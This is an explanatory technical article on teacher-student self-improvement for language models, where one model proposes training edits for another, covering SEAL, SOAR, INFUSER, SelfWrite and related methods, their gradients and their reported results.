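# Teacher-student self-improvement, in which one model learns to propose training edits for another

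## Teachers, students and training edits

Teacher-student self-improvement is a family of methods for training language models. One model, the teacher, writes training material for another, the student. Reinforcement learning then updates the teacher based on how much that material improves the student.

In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) describe SOAR, a system in which one copy of a small language model, the teacher, writes mathematics exercises to train another copy, the student. They collected competition problems that the model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. The teacher, which never saw these problems, wrote sets of 64 short exercises with answers, such as finding the roots of the polynomial x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 (1, 2 and 3). The student trained briefly on a set and then attempted a sample of the hard problems.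 If it did better than before, the teacher received a higher reward, which made it more likely to write similar exercises. In a plain-language account of SOAR, Sundaram and colleagues explain that this might work because a model that cannot solve a difficult calculus problem can probably still write simple chain-rule exercises, and practice on those may help it solve the hard problem.

The *teacher*, which some papers call the generator, proposer or challenger, is the model that proposes training edits. The edits change the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of the *student*, also called the solver or target model. A *training edit* is anything the teacher proposes that changes how the student trains. In SOAR the edits are exercises with answers, but an edit can also be an explanation, a paraphrased article or a setting such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training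 step moves the weights. A *self-edit* is an edit that a model writes and then trains on.

Training runs in two nested loops. The *inner loop* trains the student on the teacher's edits, and the *outer loop* trains the teacher on the results. Researchers judge the student's improvement on the *target set*, a set of tasks with trusted answers. Sundaram and colleagues used half of their hard problems as the target set and kept the other half for a final test.

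In symbols, let φ stand for the teacher's weights, θ for the student's, X for a set of edits sampled from the teacher and D for the target set. The outer loop looks for the φ that gives the highest average value of

R(θ′(X), D), where θ′(X) = Update(θ, X).

Update is the inner loop, and R is the updated student's score. This is *bilevel optimisation*, because the objective of one optimisation problem depends on the solution of another. The textbook approach differentiates through every step of the student's training, which becomes intractable when there are many steps. SOAR avoids this by treating the inner loop as a black box that takes edits and returns a score.

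### Where the setup comes from

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) present SEAL, a system in which a single language model writes its own training material, called self-edits, and learns to write better material. They briefly note that a separate teacher model could instead propose edits for a student, with reinforcement learning used to train the teacher to maximise the student's improvement, but they did not test this. For the term "teacher-student" they cite a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean on distillation, in which a student learns to imitate a teacher's outputs.

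*Learning To Simulate* (2018) describes an earlier version of this idea, in which a policy chooses the settings of a simulator. The simulator produces a dataset, a separate model trains on it, and that model's accuracy on validation data becomes the policy's reward. With language models, the edit can be any text the teacher can write, rather than a handful of simulator settings.

### How the models learn

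Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict example texts. At each point in a text, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next gets a higher probability. This requires only examples, so the model can learn without attempting a task or getting anything right.

Changing every weight takes a lot of compute when the outer loop requires hundreds of separately trained students, so Zweiger and colleagues use low-rank adapters in the inner loop. An adapter leaves an original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. Training changes only B and A. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-32 adapter has about 262,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

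Reinforcement learning works from rewards instead of examples. The model produces outputs, each output gets a reward, and the algorithm makes well-rewarded outputs more probable. With a policy gradient, the weights move in the direction given by the average of

reward(x) × ∇ log π(x),

where x is a sampled output, π(x) is the probability the model assigns to it, and ∇ log π(x) is the direction that raises this probability fastest. The reward enters only as a multiplier, so nobody has to differentiate it. It can come from a procedure as long and opaque as training a student and giving it a test, which is why policy gradients suit the outer loop.

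A reward of 0.3 may be excellent for one prompt and poor for another, so most algorithms compare it with a baseline. Two popular algorithms, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), calculate the baseline from a group of outputs sampled for the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other outputs in the group. Neither needs a second network to predict rewards, according to a chapter outline from the publisher Manning. Suppose four outputs earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. RLOO scores the successful output at 1 and each of the others at −0.33, while GRPO scores them at about 1.73 and −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) explains that a positive score in GRPO means only that an output beat the group's average. So if every set of edits in a teacher's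 group harms the student, the least harmful set still gets a positive score.

In RL with verifiable rewards, an automatic check supplies the reward. This is usually 1 if the answer is equivalent to a reference answer and 0 if it is not, which is the form *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives for GRPO. When the answers in a group are all wrong or all right, their rewards are equal, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from comparing them. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) show in *LILO* that most existing methods provably fail to learn from questions the model always or never answers correctly. Easier exercises avoid this problem because the student solves them some of the time.

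Researchers often report results on hard problems as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem once in 400 attempts on average has a 73% chance of failing 128 attempts in a row, but about an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 new ones. Sundaram and colleagues drew new samples for their evaluation, so problems with a record of 0 out of 128 had a starting pass@32 of roughly 8%. In their results, "could not solve before" therefore means a very low success rate.

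### Which model does reinforcement learning train?

A phrase like "reinforcement learning on self-generated problems" leaves it unclear whether the reinforcement learning trains the teacher, the student or both.

SOAR trains both the teacher and the student by reinforcement learning. So does INFUSER (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *INFUSER*), in which the teacher writes questions and answers from a pool of documents. In other systems, only the teacher learns by reinforcement, and the student learns by supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) uses this approach with reinforcement-learned teachers, or RLTs, which write explanations of problems whose solutions they already have. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (Thrush, Park and colleagues, 2026) also uses it, with a method called Dataset Policy Gradient. SEAL combines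 reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning in the same way, but a single model is both teacher and student.

Reinforcement learning can also train the student alone. Chen and colleagues compare INFUSER with a version in which the student learns from the questions of a teacher whose weights stay fixed. That version has an inner loop but no outer loop, so the teacher cannot adapt to what the student needs.

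| System | What the teacher writes | How the student trains | What the teacher's reward measures | Weights and starting checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL, Zweiger and colleagues | Notes on a passage, or choices of data augmentation and training settings | Supervised fine-tuning with low-rank adapters | Performance on the task after the update | One shared set of weights |
| RLT, Cetin and colleagues | Explanations that connect a question to its known solution | Supervised fine-tuning, after the teacher's training ends | How probable a student finds the solution after reading the explanation, less a penalty for steps the student finds implausible | Separate weights; the teacher and the student that scores it both descend from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
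| SOAR, Sundaram and colleagues | Mathematics problems with answers | Reinforcement learning | Accuracy on the target set after training minus accuracy before | Separate weights, same starting checkpoint |
| INFUSER, Chen and colleagues | Questions and answers drawn from documents | Reinforcement learning | An influence score: a gradient-based estimate of how much a question would help on the target set | Separate weights, same starting checkpoint |
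| Dataset Policy Gradient, Thrush and colleagues | Paraphrases of Wikipedia articles | Supervised fine-tuning | A gradient-based estimate of each text's effect on a chosen measure | Separate weights; the teacher starts from Llama 3.2 Instruct, the student from Llama 3.2 Instruct or GPT-2 |

Dataset Policy Gradient fits the definition of a target set least well, because its measure can be anything with a usable gradient, including a property of the student's weights. In one experiment, training on the teacher's paraphrases left the pattern of a QR code in those weights.

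### Tutors, judges and adversaries

A tutor that helps only within a conversation can be trained with almost the same reward as SOAR's teacher. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sherpa*, trained an 8-billion-parameter tutor to help a 1.7-billion-parameter student with mathematics. The reward was the student's success rate when it could see the conversation minus its success rate when it could not. Across seven types of simulated student, average accuracy was 36% without help, 48.6% after a conversation with the untrained tutor and 69.0% after one with the trained tutor.

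The student's weights stay frozen throughout, however, so the student loses any gain once the conversation is removed, whereas a training edit keeps its effect after the text has gone. The two arrangements also differ in how easily the helper can leak answers. Sherpa's tutor is given the exact test problem, so Xu and colleagues had to add a checker that blocks any message revealing the final answer. SOAR's teacher has no access to the target problems, so it cannot leak their answers. RLT is a borderline case because a frozen student reads each explanation to produce the reward, but the finished explanations are later used to fine-tune students.

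A judge reads what the student has written and returns a verdict. When Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL on questions about factual passages, they used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as a grader. It received the question, the reference answer and the student's answer, and replied yes or no. As a grader, it wrote nothing for the student to train on, and its weights did not change in response to the student's progress. Teacher and judge are easier to confuse in SOAR and INFUSER, where the teacher writes the reference answers and an automatic check compares the student's answers with them. The teacher therefore decides what counts as correct, and is sometimes wrong, but it does not read the student's answers.

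An adversary also writes problems, but its reward rises when the student fails. It can succeed with an ambiguous question or a wrong reference answer, which may not help the student. A common compromise is to reward difficulty, with the highest reward for problems the student solves about half the time. Chen and colleagues object that a flawed question may still score well, because bad wording and wrong reference answers can also make it seem difficult. INFUSER rewards its teacher for questions that should improve the student on the target set, and gives no reward for failure itself.

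Even so, Chen and colleagues point out that the game between their two models is not strictly cooperative in the game-theoretic sense. The student's objective is to agree with the teacher's reference answers, while the teacher's objective is to improve the student's accuracy on questions with verified answers. An edit can increase the student's agreement with the teacher while lowering its accuracy, and the outer loop is meant to make such edits less likely.

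## One model that writes its own training edits

In SEAL, the teacher's weights φ and the student's weights θ are the same, so reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning both update the same model.

### How SEAL learns to write self-edits

Zweiger and colleagues train the model on pairs, each made up of a context C and a test τ. In their experiment on factual knowledge, C is a passage and τ is a handful of questions about it with reference answers. Each pass through the loop has five steps:

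1. Draw a pair (C, τ).
2. Show the model C, without the test, and sample a self-edit.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the self-edit.
4. Test the copy on τ.
5. If the self-edit helped, train the original model to make it more probable when the model sees C.

SEAL discards the copy after the test. This training is meant to teach the model what kind of notes to write, rather than to store the passages. After the outer loop finishes, the model can write a self-edit for a new context without a test, and whoever runs it can keep the resulting update.

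In symbols, the outer loop looks for the θ that gives the highest average value of

r(SE, τ, θ), with SE sampled from π_θ(· | C).

SE is the self-edit, and π_θ(· | C) is the distribution of texts the model writes after reading C. The reward r is 1 if fine-tuning on SE improves the model's performance on τ, and 0 otherwise. An edit that raises accuracy from 20% to 40% therefore gets the same reward as one that raises it from 20% to 100%. The knowledge experiment instead rewards only the best of five self-edits for a passage.

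The weights enter this objective twice, because they determine both which self-edits the model writes and how much it gains from them. A self-edit's reward measures how much it helped one version of the model, so it can become outdated as the model changes, whereas a correct answer to an arithmetic problem stays correct. For example, a list of dates might earn a reward because the model did not know them, but a few updates later the same list might add nothing. Zweiger and colleagues therefore train on-policy, sampling new self-edits from the current model in every round and measuring their effect on that same model.

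The researchers tried on-policy algorithms, including GRPO and PPO (proximal policy optimisation, which limits how far each update moves the model's output probabilities), but found training unstable. They settled on ReST^EM, a simpler method that uses rejection sampling followed by supervised fine-tuning. The model writes several self-edits, the inner loop tests them, and the algorithm discards the failures and fine-tunes the model to reproduce the successes.

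With a reward of 0 or 1, this is still a form of policy gradient. Failed self-edits contribute zero to the average of reward(x) × ∇ log π(x), which leaves the gradient that supervised fine-tuning computes on the successful ones. (This treats the reward as a constant, omitting a term that arises because the reward depends on θ.) ReST^EM trains only on successful outputs, whereas GRPO also lowers the probability of below-average ones.

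### Learning facts from passages

The knowledge experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model, and passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset drawn from Wikipedia. The model can understand these passages when they are in its prompt, but cannot reliably answer questions about them from memory. In response to a prompt, the model listed implications of a passage. The student trained on the passage and this list, then answered the questions without seeing the passage.

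In each round of the outer loop, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. Each passage has only about five questions, so one extra correct answer raises the accuracy on that passage by about 20 points. To reduce this noise, Zweiger and colleagues ran the inner loop three times per self-edit with different random seeds and averaged the results. They kept the best self-edit for each passage and fine-tuned the model on these 50 examples.

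After two rounds they tested the model on 200 other passages with 974 questions in total. In the single-passage test, the student started afresh for each passage. In the 200-passage test, it trained once on material from all the passages, with five self-edits for each. The first version of the paper, from June 2025, gives these accuracies:

| Training material | Single passage | 200 passages together |
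|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own implications, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's implications, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, so almost all of the single-passage gain came from the added implications. GPT-4.1 served as a separate teacher, writing implications for Qwen to learn from, but it was not trained and got no feedback on which ones helped. On single passages, its implications raised Qwen's score by 6.6 points more than Qwen's own did before reinforcement learning. The outer loop then added 7.3 points to Qwen's result with its own implications, which closed the gap.

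SEAL's final lead of 0.7 points over GPT-4.1 in the single-passage setting amounts to about seven of the 974 questions. The standard error of each accuracy figure is about 1.6 points even if the questions are independent, so the result is best read as a tie.

The 200-passage result changed in an expanded version of the paper, which came out in autumn 2025 according to VentureBeat. A short summary by SLT Creative, *Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL)* (2025), gives 58.2% for SEAL and 59.4% for GPT-4.1's material, reversing their order from the first version. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, also give 58.2% for SEAL in this setting. Zweiger and colleagues had originally attributed lower accuracy with 200 passages to interference between them, but the new figure is higher than the accuracy with single passages, so the drop they were explaining is no longer there.

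In the revised paper, Zweiger and colleagues also compare SEAL with Generative Adapter, a trained network that turns a context directly into low-rank weights. They found that Generative Adapter did better on single passages.

### How much depends on the prompt

Reinforcement learning often made the model's lists of implications longer. Zweiger and colleagues repeated the single-passage experiment with four other prompts to test whether a different instruction could do the same.

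| What the prompt asks for | Before reinforcement learning | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implications | 39.7% | 43.7% | 47.0% |
| A long list of implications | 49.3% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
| A very long list of implications | 45.0% | 51.5% | 52.1% |
| Several rewrites of the passage | 49.4% | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| Questions and answers | 37.3% | 42.8% | 48.7% |

Adding the word "long" to the prompt helped more than two rounds of reinforcement learning on the original prompt, and so did asking for rewrites. Reinforcement learning still improved results with every prompt. The gain was 11.4 points for questions and answers but only 2.5 for the long list, where results got slightly worse in the second round.

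This complicates the comparison with GPT-4.1, whose 46.3% came from the plain implications prompt. Qwen scored 3.1 points higher with its own rewrites and no reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that the outer loop can improve a given prompt, but a researcher who tries a few prompts by hand may get a similar gain with much less compute.

### Choosing settings for puzzles

In the second experiment, Zweiger and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on puzzles from ARC (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus), in which a few pairs of input and output grids illustrate a rule and the model must apply it to a new grid. Here the model's self-edit is a short list of settings rather than new text to learn from. It switches four kinds of data augmentation on or off, such as rotated or resized copies of the examples, and sets the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. It also specifies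 whether the student learns to predict every token or only those in the output grids. Existing code then builds the training data and fine-tunes the student.

The outer loop ran for one round on 11 puzzles, with 15 self-edits for each. A self-edit earned a reward of 1 if the fine-tuned student solved the held-out grid. Zweiger and colleagues also discarded self-edits that required more than 375 training steps.

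For the final test, the model wrote five self-edits for each of eight new puzzles. Of these 40 self-edits, 72.5% led to a correct answer, compared with 20% for self-edits from the model before reinforcement learning. Without any fine-tuning, the model solved none of the puzzles.

These percentages are weak evidence about performance on ARC as a whole. Zweiger and colleagues picked the eight test puzzles because the model could solve them with the best known hand-designed settings, which is why those settings score 100%. The 40 attempts also come from only eight puzzles, so a setting that suits one puzzle can count up to five times. The experiment also doesn't show that the model fits its settings to each puzzle. Zweiger and colleagues defend the small training set by noting that one configuration had worked for all tasks in earlier research, so the model only had to learn a fixed self-edit.

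### Cost, forgetting and the need for tests

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses a reward that takes little compute, such as a comparison between two short answers, but SEAL has to fine-tune and test a model to get each reward. One round of the knowledge experiment takes 50 passages × 5 self-edits × 3 seeds = 750 inner loops, which took about six hours on two H100 GPUs. The next round needs another 750 because old samples become outdated. The smaller puzzle experiment took two to three hours on one GPU.

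SEAL also has no built-in protection against catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what a model learned earlier. Zweiger and colleagues tested this by keeping the updates instead of discarding them. The model received eight passages in sequence, wrote a self-edit for each and trained on it. After every update, it answered the questions on all the passages so far. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined as the updates accumulated, but did not collapse.

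This is unsurprising because the reward tests a self-edit only on questions about its own passage. A self-edit that teaches the model the new passage but makes it forget three old ones can still get a reward of 1. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalizing worse performance on earlier tasks, or restricting updates to directions in the weights that interfere less with existing knowledge. Jyothish Pari, one of the paper's lead authors, told VentureBeat that reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, which SEAL uses in its inner loop.

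The outer loop also needs a test for every context. SQuAD supplies questions with each passage, but most documents have none, so the method cannot train on ordinary unlabelled text. Zweiger and colleagues propose that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context window. The model would then write both the self-edit and the test that decides its reward, and could increase that reward by writing easy questions.

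Pari also told VentureBeat that larger models write more useful self-edits, citing an experiment in the revised paper. At that point the team had not tested whether the skill transfers to entirely new domains or model architectures.

### More text or better text

Tang and colleagues asked whether the outer loop is worth running when synthetic text is plentiful. They used the same model and 200 passages as Zweiger and colleagues. Increasing the number of self-edits per passage from 5 to 27 raised accuracy from 58.2% to 70.74%, a larger gain than SEAL's reinforcement learning achieved with any of the five prompts.

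Their own method, SPA, has no outer loop. It repeatedly applies seven fixed prompts to generate texts such as key concepts, case studies, a discussion between two readers or a teacher-style explanation. They generated up to 3,200 texts per passage, about 120 million tokens in total, and gave every method they compared the same number of training tokens. At that scale, SPA matched or outperformed SEAL.

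Tang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can make a small amount of text more useful, but that the trained model's texts become too similar as it generates more of them. SEAL's advantage is therefore clearest when each passage gets only a few self-edits. When each passage gets many, the outer loop's compute may be better used to generate more varied text.

### Letting the model choose its own strategy

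SEAL's model fills in a template that a person wrote. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let the model write the template as well, along with the fine-tuning settings. They used Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before it answers, because earlier Qwen models often failed to produce usable templates.

In each round, the model proposed five templates and filled each one three times for each of 50 passages, making 750 self-edits. A ReST^EM-style update then trained it on the two best template-and-text pairs for each passage. In one version, the model also received an archive of the two best and two worst templates so far. Cheong and colleagues seeded this archive with templates based on SEAL's prompts, including its rewrite prompt.

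They compared both versions with SEAL's implications and rewrite prompts on 200 validation passages. Round 0 is the model before any outer-loop training. Most of the 95% confidence intervals are about ±3 points.

| Round | Implications prompt | Rewrite prompt | Own templates, no archive | Own templates, with archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3% | 50.3% | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 26.3% | 46.9% | 27.9% | 39.5% |
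| 2 | 23.9% | 45.6% | 27.9% | 45.1% |
| 3 | 27.9% | 43.6% | 28.1% | 37.7% |
| 4 | 27.4% | 40.7% | 28.7% | 36.5% |

The model's own templates never beat the rewrite prompt as it stood before training. Without an archive, the model drifted towards metaphors, conditional statements and paradoxes, which preserved few of the facts needed to answer the questions. With an archive, it started badly because it chose a learning rate high enough to damage the student. Two early templates with excessive learning rates then replaced the two worst entries in the archive, and Cheong and colleagues think that seeing these failures helped the model change its approach. By round 2 it reached 45.1% with a template that combined paraphrases and implications. That template was close to a mixture of the two best human-written templates in the archive, which none of the model's own templates ever displaced.

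The model also quickly stopped exploring. The average similarity between the five templates in a round, where 1 means identical, rose from 0.79 to about 0.92 without the archive and from 0.81 to 0.98 with it. Cheong and colleagues attribute this to the ReST^EM update. A template that does slightly better than the others on many passages fills most of the fine-tuning data, and the model then imitates it almost exclusively. They suggest rewarding novelty or trying reinforcement learning algorithms that shift probabilities more gently.

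The rewrite prompt's score fell steadily with training, from 50.3% to 40.7%, whereas Zweiger and colleagues had seen it rise from 49.4% to 55.6%. The rewrites also became shorter from round to round. Cheong and colleagues suspect that longer rewrites contain more facts but also more small errors, so selection favours short ones that make fewer errors but leave facts out. But their setup differed from SEAL's. They left the original passage out of the training material, kept two winners per passage instead of one, used a different model and grader, and reused fine-tuning settings that Zweiger and colleagues had tuned for Qwen2.5. Any of these differences could have contributed to the decline. Leaving out the passage is a plausible cause because it removes the only text certain to be accurate.

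### Writing weights instead of training data

Two papers from November 2026 describe methods that don't use fine-tuning. *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) presents SelfWrite, a system in which a 27-billion-parameter model writes a program that changes its own weights directly. For example, the program might compare a layer's activations (the numbers it computes for a given input) on problems the model got right and wrong, then remove the direction in which they differ. No gradient step trains the model, either as the editor or as the model being edited, so this is not a training edit in the sense used for SEAL.

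Zhang and Li object that SEAL discards its adapted weights, so the improved student does not write the next edit. In SelfWrite, eight sessions each propose a change, and the system tests the changes on 500 mathematics problems whose text the model cannot see. The system makes the change with the largest gain permanent, and the altered model writes the next set of proposals.

The first four generations gained 1.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70 points on these problems, and the fifth gained nothing. Picking the best of eight proposals by their scores on the same problems tends to favour lucky ones, so a separate test set gives a fairer estimate. Accuracy on that set rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, equivalent to about seven more correct answers out of 500.

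*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports a larger effect. A 27-billion-parameter model became 6.6 points more accurate on 490 unseen problems after an edit it made in a single conversation. However, each editing session started from the original weights, so the experiment does not test whether a model that has improved itself also becomes better at writing edits.

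## What changes when the teacher has its own weights

SEAL uses the same weights to write self-edits and to learn from them. Having a separate teacher write the edits barely changes the objective, but it does change the gradient.

### One part of the gradient disappears

Let e be an edit and r(e, θ) the reward when a student with weights θ trains on e and then takes the test. E means the average over sampled edits.

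| | Shared weights | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Average of r(e, θ), with e sampled from π_θ | Average of r(e, θ), with e sampled from π_φ |
| What the outer loop changes | θ | φ, while θ stays fixed |
| Gradient | E[r(e, θ) ∇_θ log π_θ(e)] + E[∇_θ r(e, θ)] | E[r(e, θ) ∇_φ log π_φ(e)] |

With shared weights, the average reward is the sum of π_θ(e) × r(e, θ) over all possible edits. Both factors depend on θ, so by the product rule the gradient has two terms. The term containing log π_θ makes edits with high rewards more probable. The term containing ∇_θ r changes the model so that it would do better after training on the same edits. Computing this second term would require differentiating through the fine-tuning and the test, so Zweiger and colleagues treat the reward as fixed and omit the term.

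With separate weights, φ affects the reward only through the choice of edit. The gradient therefore has no second term, and the policy gradient estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples equals the true gradient. This holds as long as each edit is freshly sampled from the current teacher and tested on a student with the same starting weights. RLOO keeps the estimate unbiased, but GRPO introduces some bias by dividing by a standard deviation that depends on the same samples. Even an unbiased estimate can be very noisy, especially when each sample requires a training run.

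A teacher and student with different names can still share weights. *CompassPlay* (2026), for example, uses φ for the teacher and θ for the student, but they share weights in its coding experiments.

### A student that is a single number

Suppose the student is a number, θ, and the right answer is θ* = 1. An edit e is also a number, and training on it moves the student a fraction α of the way towards it:

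θ′ = θ + α(e − θ).

The reward is −(θ′ − θ*)², where θ′ is the updated student and θ* = 1, so the reward is highest when θ′ = 1. The student starts at 0, α is 0.1, and the teacher samples edits from a bell curve centred on φ.

With shared weights, φ = θ, so the edits are centred on the student's own value. The average reward is −(θ − 1)² minus a constant that depends on the spread of the edits, and its gradient at θ = 0 is 2. Of this, 0.2 comes from the choice of edit, because moving the centre of the edits by one unit moves the updated student by 0.1. The other 1.8 comes from the reward's dependence on the starting student, which SEAL's estimator omits. The estimator still has the right sign here. In a network with billions of weights, the two parts can point in different directions, and a larger step would not correct the difference.

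If the student is fixed at 0 and φ varies separately, the policy gradient at φ = 0 is again 0.2, but it is now the entire gradient. The teacher can keep raising φ until 0.1 × φ = 1, which gives φ = 10. The best lesson overshoots the right answer of 1 because training moves the student only a tenth of the way to the lesson.

In this example, a shared model could not centre its lessons on 10 without becoming 10 itself. Language models are less constrained, since a prompt can ask the same model either to write exercises or to solve them. But both behaviours depend on the same weights, so training one can still alter the other.

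The best lesson also changes as the student learns. Once the student reaches the target of 1, another edit of 10 moves it to 1 + 0.1 × (10 − 1) = 1.9. For a student at θ, the best lesson is θ + (1 − θ)/0.1, which is 10 at θ = 0, 5.5 at θ = 0.5 and 1 at θ = 1. The teacher must therefore adjust its lessons to the student's current θ, even though the target stays at 1.

### The teacher leads and the student follows

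Chen and colleagues write the general bilevel problem as

maximise J(θ*(φ)) over φ, where θ*(φ) is the θ that maximises J(θ; Q_φ).

Q_φ is the set of questions and reference answers that teacher φ produces. J(θ; Q_φ) is the student's accuracy on those questions, graded against the teacher's reference answers. J(θ) is the student's accuracy on the tasks of interest, graded against verified answers. In practice, a target set represents those tasks.

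The teacher and student play a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, in which the teacher leads by choosing the material and the student follows by adapting to it. The teacher's reward depends on how the student adapts. If the teacher treated the student's final weights as fixed, no edit could affect its reward, and it would have nothing to learn from.

Rewarding the teacher for helping the student does not give the two models the same objective. In the example with numbers, each update moves the student towards the edit, so a student that trained for long enough on the lesson 10 would end up at 10. That result is perfect by the student's objective but very poor by the teacher's.

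A less artificial example comes from INFUSER. Given lecture notes on how ions cross cell membranes, the untrained teacher wrote a multiple-choice question asking which change would *not* increase the flow of ions. Its reference answer was a larger ion radius, but according to the formula in the notes, a larger radius lowers the energy barrier and so increases the flow. A student rewarded for matching this answer would be learning something false. After 90 rounds of training, the teacher used the same notes to write a question that included the formula and had a correct reference answer. Chen and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the improvement, so it does not show how often the teacher made such errors.

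The two objectives would coincide if the teacher's questions had the same distribution as the target tasks, but that would not always be desirable. Chen and colleagues see the chance to start with easier questions as one reason to use a teacher, since reinforcement learning provides little signal when the target tasks are too hard. A useful teacher may therefore write questions quite unlike the target tasks, provided that progress on them carries over.

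### Judging a lesson too soon

The general formula scores a teacher only after its student has finished training, which for a language model would require a complete training run for every teacher update. INFUSER instead scores the teacher on a single student update, using an objective that Chen and colleagues call myopic. They also see a drawback in waiting until the end, because a student needs different material at different stages and a final score does not show which material was useful when.

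Judging after only a few steps introduces a short-horizon bias, which favours edits that help quickly. This bias can be large. For the numerical student, the best fixed lesson is 10 with one step before the test, about 1.54 with ten steps, and about 1.005 with fifty. With unlimited training, the student ends up at the lesson's value, so the best lesson is 1. A dataset chosen for its effect after one step could therefore harm a student that trains on it for much longer.

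Changing the lesson after every step fixes this problem. If the teacher sets 10 and the student reaches 1, the teacher then sets 1. But this does not help when the benefit of a lesson is delayed. Suppose algebra practice adds nothing to a calculus score by itself but makes the next calculus lesson worth 10 points, while exam tips add 2 points each time. A teacher judged after each lesson will choose the tips twice and add 4 points, when algebra followed by calculus would have added 10.

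INFUSER's gains show that one-step rewards can train a useful teacher, but not how much a longer horizon would add, because the main ablations (experiments that remove or replace one component) vary the teacher, the influence score and reward scaling, not the number of student steps used to compute each reward.

### What separate weights make possible

Training one model does not directly change the other, so the teacher can specialize in writing exercises and the student in answering questions. The teacher can improve at its task without becoming a better solver. In SOAR, the trained teacher solves hard problems no better than it did before training.

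Separate weights also make it possible to return the student to an earlier checkpoint without erasing what the teacher has learned since. The outer loop can test many edits on identical copies of the student, then use the trained teacher on a new one.

The two models can differ in size, so a large model could write material for a small one that is cheaper to run. However, Chen and colleagues found that a larger teacher was not always better than one that adapted. They trained an 8-billion-parameter student with three different teachers:

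| Teacher | Gain in mathematics and physics | How it compared elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning | 7.23 points | Best on coding; within 0.3 points of the 32-billion-parameter teacher on general reasoning |
| 8 billion parameters, frozen | 2.55 points | Below the trained teacher in all four subject areas |
| 32 billion parameters, frozen | 3.28 points | Best on general reasoning and medicine |

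The student was trained with reinforcement learning in every case. Each result comes from one training run, and mathematics scores could vary by several points between runs, so the size of the trained teacher's advantage is uncertain.

Finally, a teacher with its own weights can affect the student only through its edits, which people can inspect before the student trains on them. People can read SEAL's self-edits too, but SEAL's outer loop also changes the student directly. Reading the edits may still not reveal all their effects, as with the paraphrases that left a QR code in a student's weights.

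### What they cost

INFUSER stores two full sets of weights, each with its own optimiser state. Low-rank adapters reduce the storage needed. *PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) attaches several teachers and students to one frozen 7-billion-parameter model. The base model takes up tens of gigabytes, and each adapter only tens of megabytes. Training four teachers and four students for 200 steps took about 80 hours on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, compared with 61 hours for a single adapter in both roles. All eight could share much of the computation in the base model.

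A harder problem is that the student keeps changing. In INFUSER, the average influence score started above zero, fell within about 20 rounds and then stayed close to zero. To test whether the teacher was learning, Chen and colleagues held the student and one batch of documents fixed and trained only the teacher. The centred score rose from 0.00045 to 0.00082. The teacher could therefore learn against a fixed student, and the score was probably low during normal training because the student quickly absorbs whatever is useful.

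*Skill Self-Play* (2026) also provides evidence that both sides need updating. Its teacher writes tool-use tasks, and the teacher's reward depends on how a copy of the student performs on them. Freezing both the teacher and that copy reduced the final score by 3.2 points, more than freezing either one alone. If the copy is outdated, the teacher can be rewarded for tasks that the current student no longer needs.

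*Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) avoids retraining the teacher each time. It starts from a teacher that is rewarded for tasks the current student finds challenging and penalised for departing too far from a frozen task generator. The ideal task distribution for this objective is the generator's own distribution, with exponentially more weight on more challenging tasks. These task weights can change with the student while the generator stays fixed. The method relies on difficulty as the reward, and it can only favour tasks that the frozen generator already produces.

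A separate teacher also has no access to the student's weights, since billions of weights would not fit in a prompt. Zweiger and colleagues point out that even in SEAL, the full state of the reinforcement learning problem includes the weights, while the model is given only the passage or puzzle. But SEAL's writer and learner have the same knowledge, so they are unfamiliar with the same facts. A separate teacher has to learn what the student lacks from the rewards it receives, or be given information such as a list of the student's mistakes.

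Keeping the student fixed makes the gradient cleaner but can make the teacher too specialised. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) notes that a tutor trained with one frozen student may overfit to that student's failures, and proposes training with a varied group of students. Those tutors help within a conversation and never change the student's weights, but a teacher whose edits do change the weights runs the same risk if every trial begins from the same checkpoint.

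Credit is another difficulty when one reward covers a whole dataset. For a set of n separately sampled edits, the policy gradient is the average of

R × [∇ log π_φ(e₁) + … + ∇ log π_φ(eₙ)].

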